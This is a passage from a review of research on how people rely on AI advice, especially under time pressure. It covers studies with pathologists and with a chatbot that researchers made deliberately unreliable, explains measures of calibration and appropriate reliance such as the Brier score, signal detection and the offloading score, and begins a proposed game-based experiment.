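Although the counts were equal, experts may not have resisted wrong advice equally well under both conditions. The 7% is a share of all estimates, but the AI could mislead an expert only when the expert had been right alone and the AI was wrong. For example, if the countdown reduced the number of such cases from 60 to 45, the same 19 accepted errors would rise from 32% to 42% of them.

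When experts accepted wrong advice, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that time pressure made errors more severe, though not more frequent. But chance could explain the difference in severity. Each average comes from 19 cases that varied widely, and an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from errors 4 points smaller under time pressure to errors 21 points larger.

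There is some evidence that the experts could tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this gap would appear without any AI, because someone whose first estimate was far off will probably come closer to the truth on a second look, and so closer to any accurate advice. The analysis also combines estimates made with and without the countdown, so it doesn't show whether experts were worse at telling good advice from bad when rushed.

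Rosbach and colleagues also tested whether time pressure makes experts favour advice close to their own mistaken estimate. They looked at cases in which the expert, the AI and the final answer all erred in the same direction. In these cases, each extra point of distance between the expert's first estimate and the AI's was associated with an extra 0.65 points between the final answer and the AI's estimate without a countdown, and 0.56 points with one. They conclude that this confirmation bias weakened under time pressure. But a general increase in reliance would produce the same numbers, if experts moved 44% of the way toward the AI's estimate when rushed instead of 35%, however far away it was. Because the AI was wrong in these cases, that would mean relying more on wrong advice.

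#### Experience and confidence

More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The reliance score fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, a difference of 0.18 between experts with less than five years in the field and those with more than fifteen. Relying on the AI less helps when it is wrong but hurts when it is right, and the analysis does not separate the two cases.

The relationship between experts' confidence and their reliance on the AI depended on when they rated their confidence. For each extra point on a five-point scale, reliance was 0.03 lower for ratings from the unaided session and 0.08 higher for ratings from the session with the AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* calls the unaided rating self-efficacy, but experts gave it for each individual estimate, so it measures decision confidence. It makes sense that people who were surer of their own answer would rely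 less on the AI. The aided rating is harder to interpret because confidence may lead people to accept the AI's figure, but agreeing with the AI may also make them more confident. Rosbach and colleagues give some support to the second explanation, reporting that average confidence in mistaken estimates was 3.87 when the AI's figure was close to the expert's own and 3.24 when it was not.

When the experts had the AI's help, their average confidence was 3.65 without the countdown and 3.63 with it. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as a decrease, but 0.02 points on a five-point scale is practically nothing. If people rely on an AI more under time pressure because they have started to doubt themselves, we would expect a larger drop in confidence, but the experts' reliance seems to have increased without one.

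The ratings can't rule out self-doubt, though, because the experts gave them after seeing the advice. Confidence averaged 3.30 when they worked alone and 3.64 with the AI. A rushed expert may have felt unsure, relied on the AI for that reason and then felt as confident as usual. Comparing confidence with and without the countdown in the unaided session would show whether this happened, but the published averages for each time condition come only from the aided session.

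Whatever the cause, hurried pathologists relied on the AI more but still felt sure of their answers, so a laboratory manager who checked only their confidence would have missed the change.

### Puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested discrimination with a much less reliable AI, using seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Shaw and Nave reworded their puzzles so that participants would be less likely to recognise them.

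Participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot as much as they wished. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each time with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They can't observe scrutiny directly, so they count participants as having surrendered when they consulted the chatbot and then gave its wrong answer.

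In Study 1, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory with no time limit. Those without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence by 11.7 points, from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People with access were only about 5 points more accurate overall than people without it, so the chatbot increased overconfidence from about 20 points to about 26. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

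#### The 30-second limit

Study 2 had 485 participants, most of them online. Shaw and Nave gave 228 of them 30 seconds per puzzle and the other 257 as long as they liked. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly chosen puzzle.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the puzzle without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Consulted the chatbot when they could | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
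| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit clearly made the puzzles harder, but people didn't consult the chatbot more or follow its wrong answers more often. The largest change was that they followed its right answers less often. Without the limit, they followed right answers 6 points more often than wrong ones, and with it, 5 points less often. At face value, the limit removed their slight ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

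When the chatbot is wrong, it gives a tempting answer that a hurried person is likely to think of anyway, so the results may not reflect how people judge the chatbot. Someone who opens the chat, runs short of time and types their first thought is counted as rejecting the chatbot if it was right and as following it if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave didn't ask for an answer before the advice, so it's impossible to tell from their records which people the chatbot misled and which made the same mistake on their own.

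Shaw and Nave scored unanswered puzzles as incorrect, as other researchers have done with these puzzles, so some of the fall in accuracy may come from people running out of time rather than giving wrong answers. How unanswered puzzles are counted also affects the rate at which people follow the chatbot. Imagine that 100 people consult it and it gives each of them a wrong answer. Of these, 72 adopt its answer and 10 run out of time. The rate is 72% if the unanswered puzzles count as rejections, but 80% if the analysis leaves them out. If the rate without time pressure were also 72%, time pressure would appear to have no effect on following wrong advice under the first method, but to increase it under the second.

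Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the time limit lowered accuracy from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong. The gap between these two conditions, which shows how much their success depended on the chatbot, stayed close to 60 points. Among people who used it once or never, accuracy fell from 52% to 34%. Shaw and Nave conclude that a chatbot can soften the effect of time pressure when it is right. But participants chose whether to use it, so other differences between the groups could also explain the smaller drop. The frequent users trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less.

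Shaw and Nave found that people with more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more and followed its answers more often. They found no sign that time pressure strengthened or weakened either relationship.

#### Did time pressure increase surrender?

Shaw and Nave expected people to rely on the chatbot more under time pressure, but in Study 2 participants neither consulted it more often nor followed its wrong answers more often. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the time limit lowered accuracy while reliance on the chatbot stayed strong. This is a fairer account than the common retelling that time pressure makes us surrender to AI more.

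The retelling probably comes from a later analysis in the same paper, which combines all three studies and does say that time pressure increased surrender. It looks only at puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Their responses divided roughly as follows:

| | Followed the wrong answer | Rejected it and solved the puzzle | Rejected it and were still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
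| No limit | 76% | 18% | 6% |
| 30 seconds | 80% | 6% | 14% |

Shaw and Nave's model compares people who followed the wrong answer (the first column) with those who rejected it and solved the puzzle (the second). The ratio was about 4 to 1 without the time limit and about 13 to 1 with it, which is the threefold increase in the model (odds ratio 3.19, p = 0.044). But the share of people who followed the chatbot rose by only about 4 percentage points. The bigger change was that most people who rejected its answer no longer found the right one.

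Time pressure therefore made it harder for people to correct the chatbot, but it did not clearly make them more willing to accept what it told them. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.03 to 9.88.

The 80% in this analysis should match the 72.3% in Study 2, the only study with a time limit, but it does not. The two figures would agree if about one in ten of these puzzles went unanswered and the combined analysis left them out. If so, time pressure may have made people who managed to answer slightly more likely to follow wrong advice. The number of unanswered puzzles would show whether this explanation is correct.

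#### Incentives and feedback

In Study 3, Shaw and Nave showed that people can tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones much better on these puzzles when they have incentives and feedback. They paid some of the 450 participants 20 cents for each right answer, with a chance to win more in a lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These people followed 92% of the chatbot's right answers and 58% of its wrong ones. The others, who got neither incentives nor feedback, followed 88% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

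The experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. Feedback would have let people discover that the chatbot was often wrong, which is a good reason to start checking it. Participants in Study 2 received no feedback, so whether or not they were hurried, they had to notice the errors themselves. Study 3 had no time limit, and people under time pressure may know they should check an answer but lack the time to do it.

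Even with incentives and feedback, people solved only 46% of puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% when they had no chatbot. Their confidence in each answer averaged 82% with the chatbot and 78% without it, and was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

### Finding no effect and showing that there is none

None of the three experiments found a statistically significant loss of discrimination under time pressure, but this would be reassuring only if they could have detected a loss large enough to matter.

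In the face-matching experiment, people gave up right answers for the system's wrong ones more often after a 2-second look than after a 10-second one, a difference of 13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 25 points if we treat every disagreement as independent. The uncertainty is probably greater, because the same few pairs of faces produced all the disagreements. Ruling out a harmful increase would require many more wrong verdicts from the system.

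The pathologists accepted wrong advice 19 times with time pressure and 19 times without it. Counts this small vary a lot by chance, so the result is compatible with time pressure cutting the number of accepted errors by almost half or nearly doubling it.

Shaw and Nave report how the time limit changed discrimination, people's preference for the chatbot's right answers over its wrong ones, as an odds ratio, where 1 means no change. Their estimate is 0.61, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.10. Without the limit, the odds of following a right answer were about 1.4 times the odds of following a wrong one. At the low end of the interval, the limit would have reversed this preference, and at the high end it would have slightly strengthened it. Most of the interval, like the estimate from the face-matching data, points toward weaker discrimination, as we would expect even from people who use an AI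 as well as possible.

If people stopped discriminating and accepted every answer, they would be right as often as the AI, so the harm would depend on its accuracy. With a system that is right 92% of the time, they would still do far better than Hua and colleagues' participants did. But if a chatbot is right only half the time, people who can solve the puzzles themselves would do much worse by accepting all its answers than by working alone.

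The pathologists' AI and the chatbot both made many errors, but neither experiment compared its AI with a more reliable version, so neither can show whether rushed people still rely less on a worse AI. For a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Under Pressure*, van Rossum (2025) gave 74 people advice that was 60% or 80% accurate. The thesis reports that time pressure made them less likely to disagree with the less accurate AI, but no more likely to rely on the more accurate one. The drone experiment by Rice and colleagues also varied both reliability and time, and the extra reliance under time pressure hurt the performance of people who had the unreliable aid.

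## How can calibration be measured in an interactive task?

Whether a deadline appears to change how people use an AI can depend on the measure. In the face-matching experiment, people changed more answers when they had less time, but changes as a share of their disagreements with the system barely rose. Applying all the measures to the same data shows their differences most clearly.

In a hypothetical example, a person uses the two-step procedure to answer 100 two-choice questions with no time limit and 100 similar ones under a deadline. The AI is right on 80 questions in each set.

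| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 70 | 60 |
| Disagreements in which the AI was right | 24 | 32 |
| Switches to the AI's right answer | 12 | 20 |
| Disagreements in which the AI was wrong | 14 | 12 |
| Right answers kept against wrong advice | 10 | 6 |
| Final answers that were right | 78 | 74 |

The person and the AI agreed on the remaining questions, and we assume that the person never changed an answer that matched the AI's. Both were right on 56 questions in the slow set and 48 in the fast set, so the final scores are 56 + 12 + 10 = 78 and 48 + 20 + 6 = 74.

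These counts describe only behaviour. Calibration concerns beliefs, so a researcher who wants to measure it also has to ask the person something.

### Trust questionnaires

In a trust questionnaire, people rate statements about a system, usually from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. It suits almost any task and takes a minute or two. But a rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any rate of success, so it can't show whether someone trusts the AI too much. At best, it shows whether trust was higher in one condition than in another.

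Kohn and colleagues warn that newcomers to the field often write their own questions without checking what those questions measure. Established questionnaires can also mix several beliefs, such as how able a system is and whether its purpose matches the user's. If a deadline changed only one of these beliefs, the average score might hardly change. A questionnaire at the end of a session also won't capture any trust people gained and lost during the session.

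Trust ratings also predict behaviour poorly. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people judged, with an AI's help, whether university students would graduate or drop out. The correlation between their trust ratings and how often they agreed with the AI was 0.25, so trust accounted for about 6% of the variance in agreement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation of 0.425, or 18% of the variance, between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice. This correlation may be stronger because a question about reliance is closer to the behaviour than one about trust.

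*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found no such relationship among 17 military aviators who managed four simulated tasks with the help of automation. Scores on two trust questionnaires didn't predict how much the aviators used the automation, but a higher workload was associated with following more of its prompts. A study of 17 people could easily miss a correlation as weak as 0.25, so this result doesn't contradict the other results.

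### Stated chances of being right

A researcher can compare a belief with reality by asking for the belief as a percentage. They might ask the person in the example how many of the 100 hurried questions the AI will get right, and how many the person will get right alone. Suppose the person says 85 for the AI and 55 for themselves.

The true figures are 80% for the AI and 60% for the person, so each belief is wrong by only 5 percentage points. But the person overestimates the AI and underestimates themselves, so they believe the AI is 30 points better than they are when it is only 20 points better. A researcher who asked only about the AI would find half of this 10-point error.

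What matters for a decision is who is more likely to be right when the two disagree. If their errors are independent, as they are in this example, the chance that the AI is right in a disagreement is

a(1 − s) / [a(1 − s) + s(1 − a)]

where a is the AI's accuracy and s is the person's. The stated beliefs imply a chance of 82%, but the true figure is 32 out of 44, or 73%. The two 5-point errors have become an error of nearly 10 points in the belief the person needs most.

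Even so, the person didn't act on their stated belief. Someone who thinks the AI is right in 82% of disagreements should switch to its answer every time unless they have a particular reason not to, but this person switched in 59% of them.

To find out whether the person knows which answers to doubt, the researcher has to ask for a percentage on each question. There are two common ways to score such answers. Calibration error sorts them into groups by the stated percentage, takes the gap between the stated and actual success rates in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated chance and the outcome:

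Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated chance that the answer to question i is right, oᵢ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and N is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. The table shows how four people would score if they judged an AI that is right on 80 of 100 questions.

| Stated chance that the AI is right | Actual rate | Average belief | Calibration error | Brier score |
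|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 0.160 |
| 85% every time | 80% | 85% | 5 points | 0.163 |
| 90% on half, 70% on half | 80% on both halves | 80% | 10 points | 0.170 |
| 100% on half, 60% on half | 100% and 60% | 80% | 0 points | 0.120 |

The person in the third row would look perfect if we measured only average belief, although their doubts are unrelated to the AI's mistakes. Calibration error shows this problem, but it is zero for both the first and last rows, even though only the person in the last row can tell which answers are safe. The Brier score distinguishes that person because it reflects both calibration and the ability to tell correct answers from mistakes.

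The Brier score is awkward for comparing calibration across deadlines, however, because it also depends on how hard the questions are. Someone who is right 70% of the time and says "70%" on every question scores 0.21. If a deadline cuts their accuracy to 60% and they correctly say "60%", their score worsens to 0.24, even though they are as well calibrated as before.

Measuring calibration error reliably requires many answers in each group of similar confidence ratings. Chance makes the success rate in a small group differ from the true rate, and every difference counts as an error. With 20 answers per group and a true rate of 80%, a perfectly calibrated person would still show an error of about 7 points on average. If people miss some deadlines, the hurried condition has fewer answers, and they will look less well calibrated for that reason alone.

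### Switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's. In the example, it rises from 78% in the slow set to 82% in the fast one. This measure counts every matching answer as reliance, including those the person would have given without the AI.

The switching rate avoids this by counting only disagreements. The person switched in 16 of 38 disagreements in the slow set (42%) and 26 of 44 in the fast one (59%), so switching rose by 17 points even though agreement rose by only 4. In Spillner and colleagues' study, the two measures had a correlation of 0.70, so people with a high agreement rate usually switched often too, but some just had the same opinions as the AI.

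For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (AI's answer − first answer)

If someone first says 40, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 55, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. (The formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis's review inverts this fraction, so someone who ignored the advice would get an infinite score.) The measure becomes erratic when the person's first answer is close to the AI's. If the first answer is 59, the AI says 60 and the person drops to 57, the weight is −2, although they changed their answer by only two. If the first answer is identical to the AI's, the weight is undefined.

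An average weight on advice of 0.5 can mean that everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or that half the people ignored it and the other half adopted it. On two-choice questions where a person's first answer differs from the advice, the weight is either 0 or 1, so the average is the rate at which people switched.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that these measures describe how much people rely on an AI, and that it is harder to measure whether they should. With a switching rate of 59%, every switch could have corrected a mistake, or a dozen could have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

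### Right and wrong advice counted separately

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two indices of appropriate reliance. Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's wrong first answers that they correct when the AI gives right advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of their right first answers that they keep when the AI gives wrong advice. Both range from 0 to 1, and someone who always relied on the AI appropriately would score 1 on each.

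In the example, relative AI reliance rises from 12/24 = 0.50 to 20/32 = 0.63 under the deadline, while relative self-reliance falls from 10/14 = 0.71 to 6/12 = 0.50. The person corrects a larger share of their own mistakes but also gives up a larger share of their right answers.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases in which the person and the AI agree at first, because nobody can tell whose judgment the person relied on. This makes sense for measuring reliance, but it excludes the 6 wrong answers that the person and the AI share in the slow set and the 8 they share in the fast set, which are more than a quarter of the person's final mistakes in each. Neither index would change if the person learned to catch these shared mistakes.

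Researchers also use the word "overreliance" for several different fractions. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 report overreliance, 10 report relative AI reliance and 9 report relative self-reliance. The same data give very different figures for overreliance depending on the definition:

| Definition of overreliance | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all its wrong answers | 10/20 = 50% | 14/20 = 70% |
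| Switches to wrong advice, as a share of disagreements in which the AI was wrong | 4/14 = 29% | 6/12 = 50% |
| Switches to wrong advice, as a share of all disagreements | 4/38 = 11% | 6/44 = 14% |

The last definition is the one in Raees and Papangelis's appendix. It makes the effect of the deadline look small because hurried people disagree with the AI more often when it is right, which increases the denominator. An overreliance of 14% in one study and 50% in another may reflect the same behavior measured under different definitions.

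Combining right and wrong advice in one number brings back the original problem. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) includes a measure of final accuracy on the questions where the person and the AI disagreed at first. In the example, this measure rises from 22/38 (58%) to 26/44 (59%), even though overall accuracy falls from 78% to 74% and the person becomes worse at telling good advice from bad. The measure rises because the AI is right in a larger share of the disagreements when the person is hurried, so switching to the AI's answer is correct more often.

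*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) instead divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, again counting only disagreements. The ratio falls from 0.50/0.29 = 1.75 to 0.63/0.50 = 1.25, which reflects the reduced ability to tell right advice from wrong. But someone who followed 7% of right advice and 4% of wrong advice would also score 1.75, despite ignoring nearly all of the AI's advice.

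Overall accuracy can also mislead. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that a change to an AI system may improve decisions merely by making people follow it more. In the example, someone who accepted every AI answer would get 80 right, more than the person got in either set, even with no ability to spot the AI's errors.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations of the AI's advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people correctly overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. So the higher combined score is not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

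### Signal detection

People may switch to the AI's answer more often because they are more willing to switch in general, or because they are better at recognising when they should. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise, provides a separate measure for each. Here the "signal" is that the AI is right when it and the person disagree. Switching to right advice is a hit, and switching to wrong advice is a false alarm.

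The method converts the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F into positions on a standard bell curve. The function z does this by reversing Φ, so z(0.50) = 0 because half the curve lies below zero. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The sensitivity, d′, measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong, and it is zero for someone who follows both equally often. The criterion, c, measures the person's overall bias for or against switching, and it is positive for someone reluctant to switch and negative for someone inclined to.

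| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 12/24 = 0.50 | 20/32 = 0.63 |
| False-alarm rate | 4/14 = 0.29 | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| d′ | 0 − (−0.57) = 0.57 | 0.32 − 0 = 0.32 |
| c | 0.28 | −0.16 |

The deadline made this person readier to switch and worse at choosing when to do so, but the switching rate showed only the greater readiness.

We can also work out how many answers they would have got right with the same d′ and the best criterion. In the slow set, they would have got about 81 right instead of 78. In the fast set, a d′ of 0.32 is so low that they would have done best to switch almost every time, which would have given 80 right answers instead of 74.

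The calculation assumes that the person's evidence follows bell curves of equal width, which is hard to check with one switch-or-keep decision per question. If someone follows all or none of the advice of one kind, researchers have to adjust the counts, because z is infinite at rates of 0 and 1. The two sets together contain only 26 disagreements in which the AI was wrong, so a fall in d′ from 0.57 to 0.32 could easily be chance.

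### The best possible use of the advice

A lower d′ could mean that the hurried person used their evidence poorly or that they had less of it. To tell which, a researcher has to work out what an ideal decision-maker would have done with the same evidence.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, provide a way to do this. Their ideal decision-maker sees the person's first answer, the AI's answer and any other information about the case, and picks whichever answer is more likely to pay off. Suppose that the person in the example also rated their confidence in each first answer as low, medium or high. Their disagreements with the AI might divide like this:

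| Confidence in first answer | Slow: AI right | Slow: person right | Fast: AI right | Fast: person right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14 | 2 | 21 | 5 |
| Medium | 7 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| High | 3 | 9 | 2 | 4 |

The ideal policy in both sets is to switch when confidence is low or medium and to keep the first answer when it is high. In the slow set, this policy gives 14 + 7 + 9 = 30 right answers among the disagreements. With the 56 questions on which both were right, the total is 86.

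Guo and colleagues then ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do if it could switch only as often as the person did. In the slow set, the person switched 16 times, so the ideal decision-maker would do best to switch in the 16 low-confidence cases. It would then get 14 + 3 + 9 = 26 of the disagreements right, for a total of 82 right answers.

| Right answers out of 100 | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
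| Better of the person alone and the AI alone | 80 | 80 |
| Ideal use of the advice | 86 | 82 |
| Ideal use with the person's number of switches | 82 | 76 |
| What the person achieved | 78 | 74 |

The gap between the second and third rows is the reliance loss, the number of answers lost by switching too often or too rarely. The gap between the third and fourth rows is the discrimination loss, the number lost by switching on the wrong questions. Under the deadline, the reliance loss grows from 4 answers to 6, while the discrimination loss shrinks from 4 to 2.

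So although the hurried person's d′ was lower, they wasted less of the evidence they had. They had less evidence to begin with because their confidence was a poorer guide to who was right. The person should have switched in 26 of 38 disagreements in the slow set (68%) and 38 of 44 in the fast one (86%), but they switched in 42% and 59%. By this standard, they relied on the AI too little in both sets, and their switching rose under the deadline by about as much as the need for it.

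This seems to conflict with the finding that the person accepted more wrong advice when hurried. Guo and colleagues identify the same apparent contradiction in published studies. People do worse than the AI alone, which is a sign of underreliance, yet they lose most of their accuracy by accepting its mistakes. The conflict disappears if we score how often people switch their answers separately from which cases they switch on.

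Guo and colleagues applied their method to an experiment with law-school admission questions. The original researchers had found no benefit from explaining the AI's answers and suspected that explanations made people rely on it too much. The new analysis showed that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance far more. Helping people tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones could therefore have done much more good than warning them to trust it less.

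In another experiment, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by combining their opinions with the AI's. So no way of presenting the advice could have made people and AI together much better than the AI alone.

The benchmark can also account for how serious different errors are, which d′ and the two indices can't. But the benchmark depends on what information the researcher includes. If that information makes every case unique, the ideal decision-maker can look up each correct answer in the data and choose correctly in every disagreement. In the example, that would raise the ideal scores to 94 and 92 and make the person look much worse. Guo and colleagues used this upper limit for their main results, then checked their conclusions by grouping similar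 cases.

They also divide each loss by the gain an ideal combination would bring over the better of the person and the AI. In the example, this gain is 6 answers in the slow set and 2 in the fast one. The person falls 8 answers short of the ideal in both sets, but dividing by the gain gives 1.3 for the slow set and 4 for the fast one. The plain number of answers is easier to interpret when comparing deadlines.

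### How the procedure changes the result

Most of these measures require a first answer, and asking for one may change what people do next. Spillner and colleagues tested this by assigning 152 people to the one-step procedure and 146 to the two-step procedure. Everyone judged the same 15 students, and the AI was wrong about four of them.

Some researchers recommend asking for a first answer to reduce overreliance, since it makes people think before they see the advice. In this study, the two-step procedure instead raised the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 58%. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into their own choice were more open to the AI's suggestion. They note that earlier studies of two-step procedures had found less overreliance, or less agreement with the AI. There were only four wrong predictions, so the result may also depend on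 which students the AI misjudged.

The procedure even affected scores on the trust questionnaire. Among people who saw explanations, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 with the two-step procedure and 3.09 with the one-step procedure. Without explanations, the averages were almost the same, at 3.20 and 3.25. Two researchers testing explanations could therefore have reached different conclusions if they had used different procedures.

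Schoeffer and colleagues prefer the one-step procedure, partly because people may cling to a first answer once they have given it. But that procedure would give a misleading picture of the person in the example. If they gave the same final answers, they would still have followed 85% of the AI's right advice in both sets, while the share of wrong advice they followed would have risen from 50% to 70%. The deadline would seem to have done only harm. We need the first answers to see that the person also corrected 20 of their own mistakes when hurried, instead of 12.

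A partial solution is to have a separate group answer the same questions without the AI. Their accuracy shows how often people would have been right alone, but not which individuals changed their minds. Spillner and colleagues didn't vary the time available, so we don't know whether asking for a first answer affects hurried and unhurried people in the same way. If it affects them differently, a two-step experiment could exaggerate or hide the effect of a deadline on people who normally see the AI's answer at once.

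### Work with no single right answer

People who write a report or build a website with an AI make requests, edit the results, ignore some suggestions and ask again, rather than accepting or rejecting a single answer. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have developed measures of appropriate reliance mostly for tasks with fixed answers, and that measures for generative AI remain scarce.

Researchers can still measure calibration if some part of the work either succeeds or fails. Before running a set of tests, a programmer can state the chance that the AI's code will pass them, and a writer can state the chance that a quoted figure matches its source. The researcher can then calculate the Brier score for these predictions, as before. For answers that are better or worse rather than right or wrong, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* counts declining advice as good self-reliance if the advice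 would not have improved the person's result.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure how much of the work people hand over. Their software records keystrokes, clicks and screenshots, and a language model turns the recording into a list of steps. For each step done with AI help, the model estimates the steps an average person would have needed without it. The score is

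(m − n) / m

where n is the number of steps the person took and m is the estimated number without the AI. Suppose a developer takes 40 steps, 4 of them with AI help, and each of those 4 would have taken 6 steps by hand. The whole job would have taken 36 + 24 = 60 steps, so the score is 20/60, or 0.33.

To test the measure, Padmakumar and colleagues gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. The average score was 0.451 with the one-hour limit and 0.308 with the four-hour limit (p = 0.018). Simpler measures did not separate the groups reliably. The AI's share of the code was 15% in the short sessions and 5% in the long ones, but it varied so much between developers that the difference was not significant (p = 0.072).

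Padmakumar and colleagues assumed that time pressure increases reliance and used the higher score in the short sessions as a sign that their measure works. The experiment therefore can't also count as independent evidence for that assumption.

The score can also rise without the person handing more work to the AI. If the developer above took the same 4 steps with the AI but only 16 alone, the score would be 20/40, or 0.50. In the experiment, developers took about the same number of AI-assisted steps in the short and long sessions (17 and 18), but fewer steps alone in the short ones (132 compared with 157). But this probably isn't the main reason for the higher score. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that each AI-assisted step replaced about eight steps of human work in the short sessions and about five in the long ones. Developers in the short sessions also reused the AI's output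 directly in 26% of their interactions, compared with 12% in the long ones.

The weakest part of the method is its estimate of the steps people would have taken without the AI. Human judges found more than 85% of a sample of these imagined steps at least moderately plausible, but the steps describe what an average person would do. A beginner and an expert who give the AI the same task therefore get the same estimate, although one may have saved an afternoon and the other ten minutes. Counting steps also treats easy and hard steps as equal effort.

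A high offloading score isn't necessarily bad, because the score doesn't measure whether the AI's work was good or whether the person should have done it themselves. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore compared the score with how well developers could answer ten questions about their own code. The correlation across all 40 developers was only −0.145, which could easily be chance. It strengthened to −0.44 after the researchers set aside 11 developers who had relied on the AI fairly heavily and still understood their code, but removing people who don't fit a pattern always makes it look stronger. Five of those 11 said they had used the AI for features they didn't know how to build, and Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that they were learning from it.

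## How would one design an experiment that isolates the effect of urgency?

To isolate the effect of urgency, an experiment must vary the time people have and keep everything else the same. The design below is a proposal, not a published study. Like the Pac-Man experiment, it uses an AI agent that plays a game and asks the participant for advice, but it changes who faces deadlines and when participants state their beliefs.

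### The game

Every few seconds, the game pauses and the player presses a direction key to advise the agent which way to go. An arrow then shows the agent's own plan, and the player presses a key again to give their final advice, which the agent carries out. In this two-step procedure, accepting the plan takes the same effort as rejecting it, one key press. The game has to pause for everyone because moving ghosts would hurry even the players who have no time limit.

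Each prompt should start from a saved position. In a continuous game, hurried players would make more mistakes and soon face worse positions than unhurried ones, so the effect of the deadline would be mixed with the effect of harder decisions. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, analysed millions of chess moves and found that the difficulty of the position predicted errors better than the player's skill or the time left. Even a small difference in positions could therefore hide the effect of a deadline.

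Every player gets 80 prompts, in two blocks of 40, drawn from a bank of several hundred positions. Fixing the number of prompts rather than the playing time gives hurried and unhurried players the same amount of experience with the agent.

For half the players, the agent's plan is right on 90% of prompts, and for the other half on 60%. Each saved position comes with the best move and a plausible mistake, such as one that a less trained version of the agent often makes. The computer chooses at random which positions show the mistake, so the wrong plans don't all fall on the hardest positions. Every ten prompts contain exactly one wrong plan for the 90% agent and four for the 60% agent. Otherwise, some players could by chance get a much better or worse agent than others in the same half.

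After each prompt, the game plays on briefly and then marks the best move, because players may not notice mistakes otherwise. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes a pilot study in which a robot guided people through a virtual maze. When the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Few AI systems give feedback as quickly as the game does, so the game would probably show people's calibration at its best.

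### Who meets a deadline, and when

The computer assigns players at random to one of four schedules, each with equal numbers for the two agents.

| Schedule | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| A | No limit | No limit |
| B | No limit | Limit |
| C | Limit | No limit |
| D | Limit | Limit |

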